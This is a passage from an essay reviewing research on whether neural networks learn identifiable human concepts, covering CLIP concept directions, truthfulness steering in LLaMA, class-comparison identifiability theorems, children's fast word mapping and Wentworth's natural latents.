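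Rajendran and colleagues also looked for linear concepts in CLIP, a family of networks that learn to match pictures with captions. A caption such as "a red flower" indicates which concepts a picture contains, so pictures that share a caption resemble a conditioned data set. The researchers gave two CLIP models computer-drawn pictures of cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids, and used logistic regression to find a direction for each known factor, such as shape. On held-out pictures, the values along the shape direction clustered around a different level for each shape. The values from the two models were also approximately linearly related, as the theorem predicts.

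The researchers needed the correct labels to find these directions, so the experiment shows that shape is easy to read from CLIP, but not that anyone could find it without labels. They also caution that their theory doesn't explain CLIP's behaviour, because CLIP's training objective doesn't directly match their framework.

A readable concept may also have no effect on what the network does. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) tests this by removing concepts from CLIP's representation of 5,000 pictures. Removing the ten most influential concepts changed the predicted class for 16.9% of the pictures, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. This shows that some of the influential concepts affect CLIP's predictions, though a gap is unsurprising when one group was chosen for its influence.

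In another version of their paper, *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues tried to change one concept, truthfulness, in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that truthfulness is linear and shifted the model's internal values from false towards true. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing method they tried. Their method also changed the model's other predictions more than that method did. The gain suggests that the shift is related to truthfulness, but the model still got most answers wrong.

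### Comparing classes

Conditioning requires someone to select examples of each concept. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, instead use labels for whole classes, such as sharks and turtles, and aim to recover concepts that nobody has labelled. In their model, each class affects only some of the concepts, and the concepts are independent once we know the class, so the class is an auxiliary variable.

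Under their first theorem, comparing two classes separates the concepts that only one class has from those of the other class. Comparing sharks with turtles, for example, could separate a shark's sleek body and predatory habits from a turtle's shell, but it need not separate the sleek body from the predatory habits.

Isolating every concept that varies with class requires a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, some class must have it, and one or more other classes must lack it but together have all the other concepts. Suppose the concepts are wing size, fur thickness and swimming speed. Bats have wings and fur, penguins have wings and swim, and otters have fur and swim. Otters lack only wings, so comparing them with bats isolates wing size. Penguins lack only fur and bats lack only swimming, so the same method isolates the other two concepts.

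Three animals are enough, whereas a standard theorem on auxiliary variables would require seven classes. If the learner chooses a model with no more links between classes and concepts than the true process has, and the classes affect the concepts in sufficiently varied ways, the learner recovers these concepts component-wise. It recovers concepts that don't vary with class, such as the lighting, only as a block. If a data set contains only dog breeds that all bark and have fur, the condition on varied effects fails and the learner can't separate barking from fur. The theorem on pairs still covers any concepts that differ between breeds.

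In simulations with three to six class-dependent concepts, Zheng and colleagues recovered the concepts more accurately when the data satisfied their structural conditions than when it didn't. They also applied their method to five collections of photographs and handwritten characters. In photographs of pullovers, the recovered variables seemed to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. In a collection of faces, some concepts remained mixed. The true concepts behind these images are unknown, so this part of the evidence depends on whether the changes in the images look meaningful to people.

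Independence within each class is a strong assumption. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wings and feathers are independent once we know that an animal is a bird, but many traits vary together within a class, as height and weight do among dogs. A learner that requires independent variables may replace height and weight with overall size and build, which are reasonable concepts but not the ones a person asked for.

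### What fast word learning suggests

Children seem to need far fewer labels than these theorems require. *What does it take to learn a word* describes early research suggesting that children can link a new word to an object after a single exposure, an ability psychologists sometimes call fast mapping. A toddler who hears a parent call one animal a cow may correctly point out a second cow on the first try.

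*Towards a less bullshit model of semantics* argues that children must narrow down a word's possible meanings before they hear it, presumably by learning about the world without labels. Suppose a child's visual input contains a million bits, and a word could refer to any yes-or-no function of it. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions, so singling one out would take 2^1,000,000 bits, and no child could hear enough examples. With 10,000 candidates, about 13 bits would be enough.

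Wentworth and Lorell propose that natural latents are among these candidates. If a child has already formed a cluster for cows, a single example can attach the word "cow" to it. The uniqueness theorem would also explain why a parent and child mean the same thing by the word, if both their clusters are natural latents over the same parts of the world.

The argument shows that children consider few meanings plausible, but not that those meanings are natural latents. A comment on the essay points out that children and adults may have similar expectations. If someone from Earth mentions "the moon", another person from Earth will know which one, even though the galaxy contains many moons. Parents and children might likewise agree on concepts that fail both conditions, because they have similar brains and lives. Such agreement would be little help to Alice if Bob is a neural network. The comments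 also suggest that people describe the world objectively in part because they need to communicate, and a system that only predicts its own observations doesn't need to.

How quickly children learn words is also less clear than the argument assumes. Schoener, Johnson and Suanda (2025), in *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events*, note that children often hear new words in situations that fit more than one meaning. Researchers still disagree about whether children learn from these situations gradually. A child who picks out the right object once may also know only part of the word's meaning.

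### What people care about

People often care about things that ordinary observations don't determine. Alice may want her friend's affection to be sincere, but a perfect pretender would behave the same way. Observing the friend in more situations won't make sincerity redundant, because none of the observations depends on it. Bob could predict everything the friend does without representing sincerity, and the theorem gives Alice no reason to expect that he represents it.

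Even when a natural latent is unique, a word need not refer to it. Two photographs of the same dog may reveal which dog it is, and therefore its breed and species. Photographs of two different dogs may share only the species. Someone who points at a dog and uses an unfamiliar word could mean the individual dog, its breed or its species. Breed and species are functions of the dog's identity, so Bob's latents contain all three if they contain its identity, but uniqueness doesn't determine which one the word refers to. Further examples of what the word does and doesn't apply to can settle this, as the labels did for pressure.

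Alice could also find all her own concepts in Bob's model and still fail to understand it. A comment on *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics* argues that if Bob uses something incomprehensible as a key step in his reasoning, Alice should count this as a failure. A reply accepts that AI systems may well use many concepts that are hard to translate, and that if they do, these concepts would be the most important part of the problem. Redundancy in Alice's concepts doesn't help with this, because it guarantees only that Bob's latents contain hers.

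Wentworth has also warned against applying the theory directly to language models, saying that anyone who tries is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He currently plans to work out the core theory of agency before turning to applications. I think one difficulty is that a language model predicts text rather than the things the text describes. We can estimate a gas's temperature from any region of it, but two paragraphs about the gas may never mention its temperature. The paragraphs might instead share a topic, a language and an author's style.
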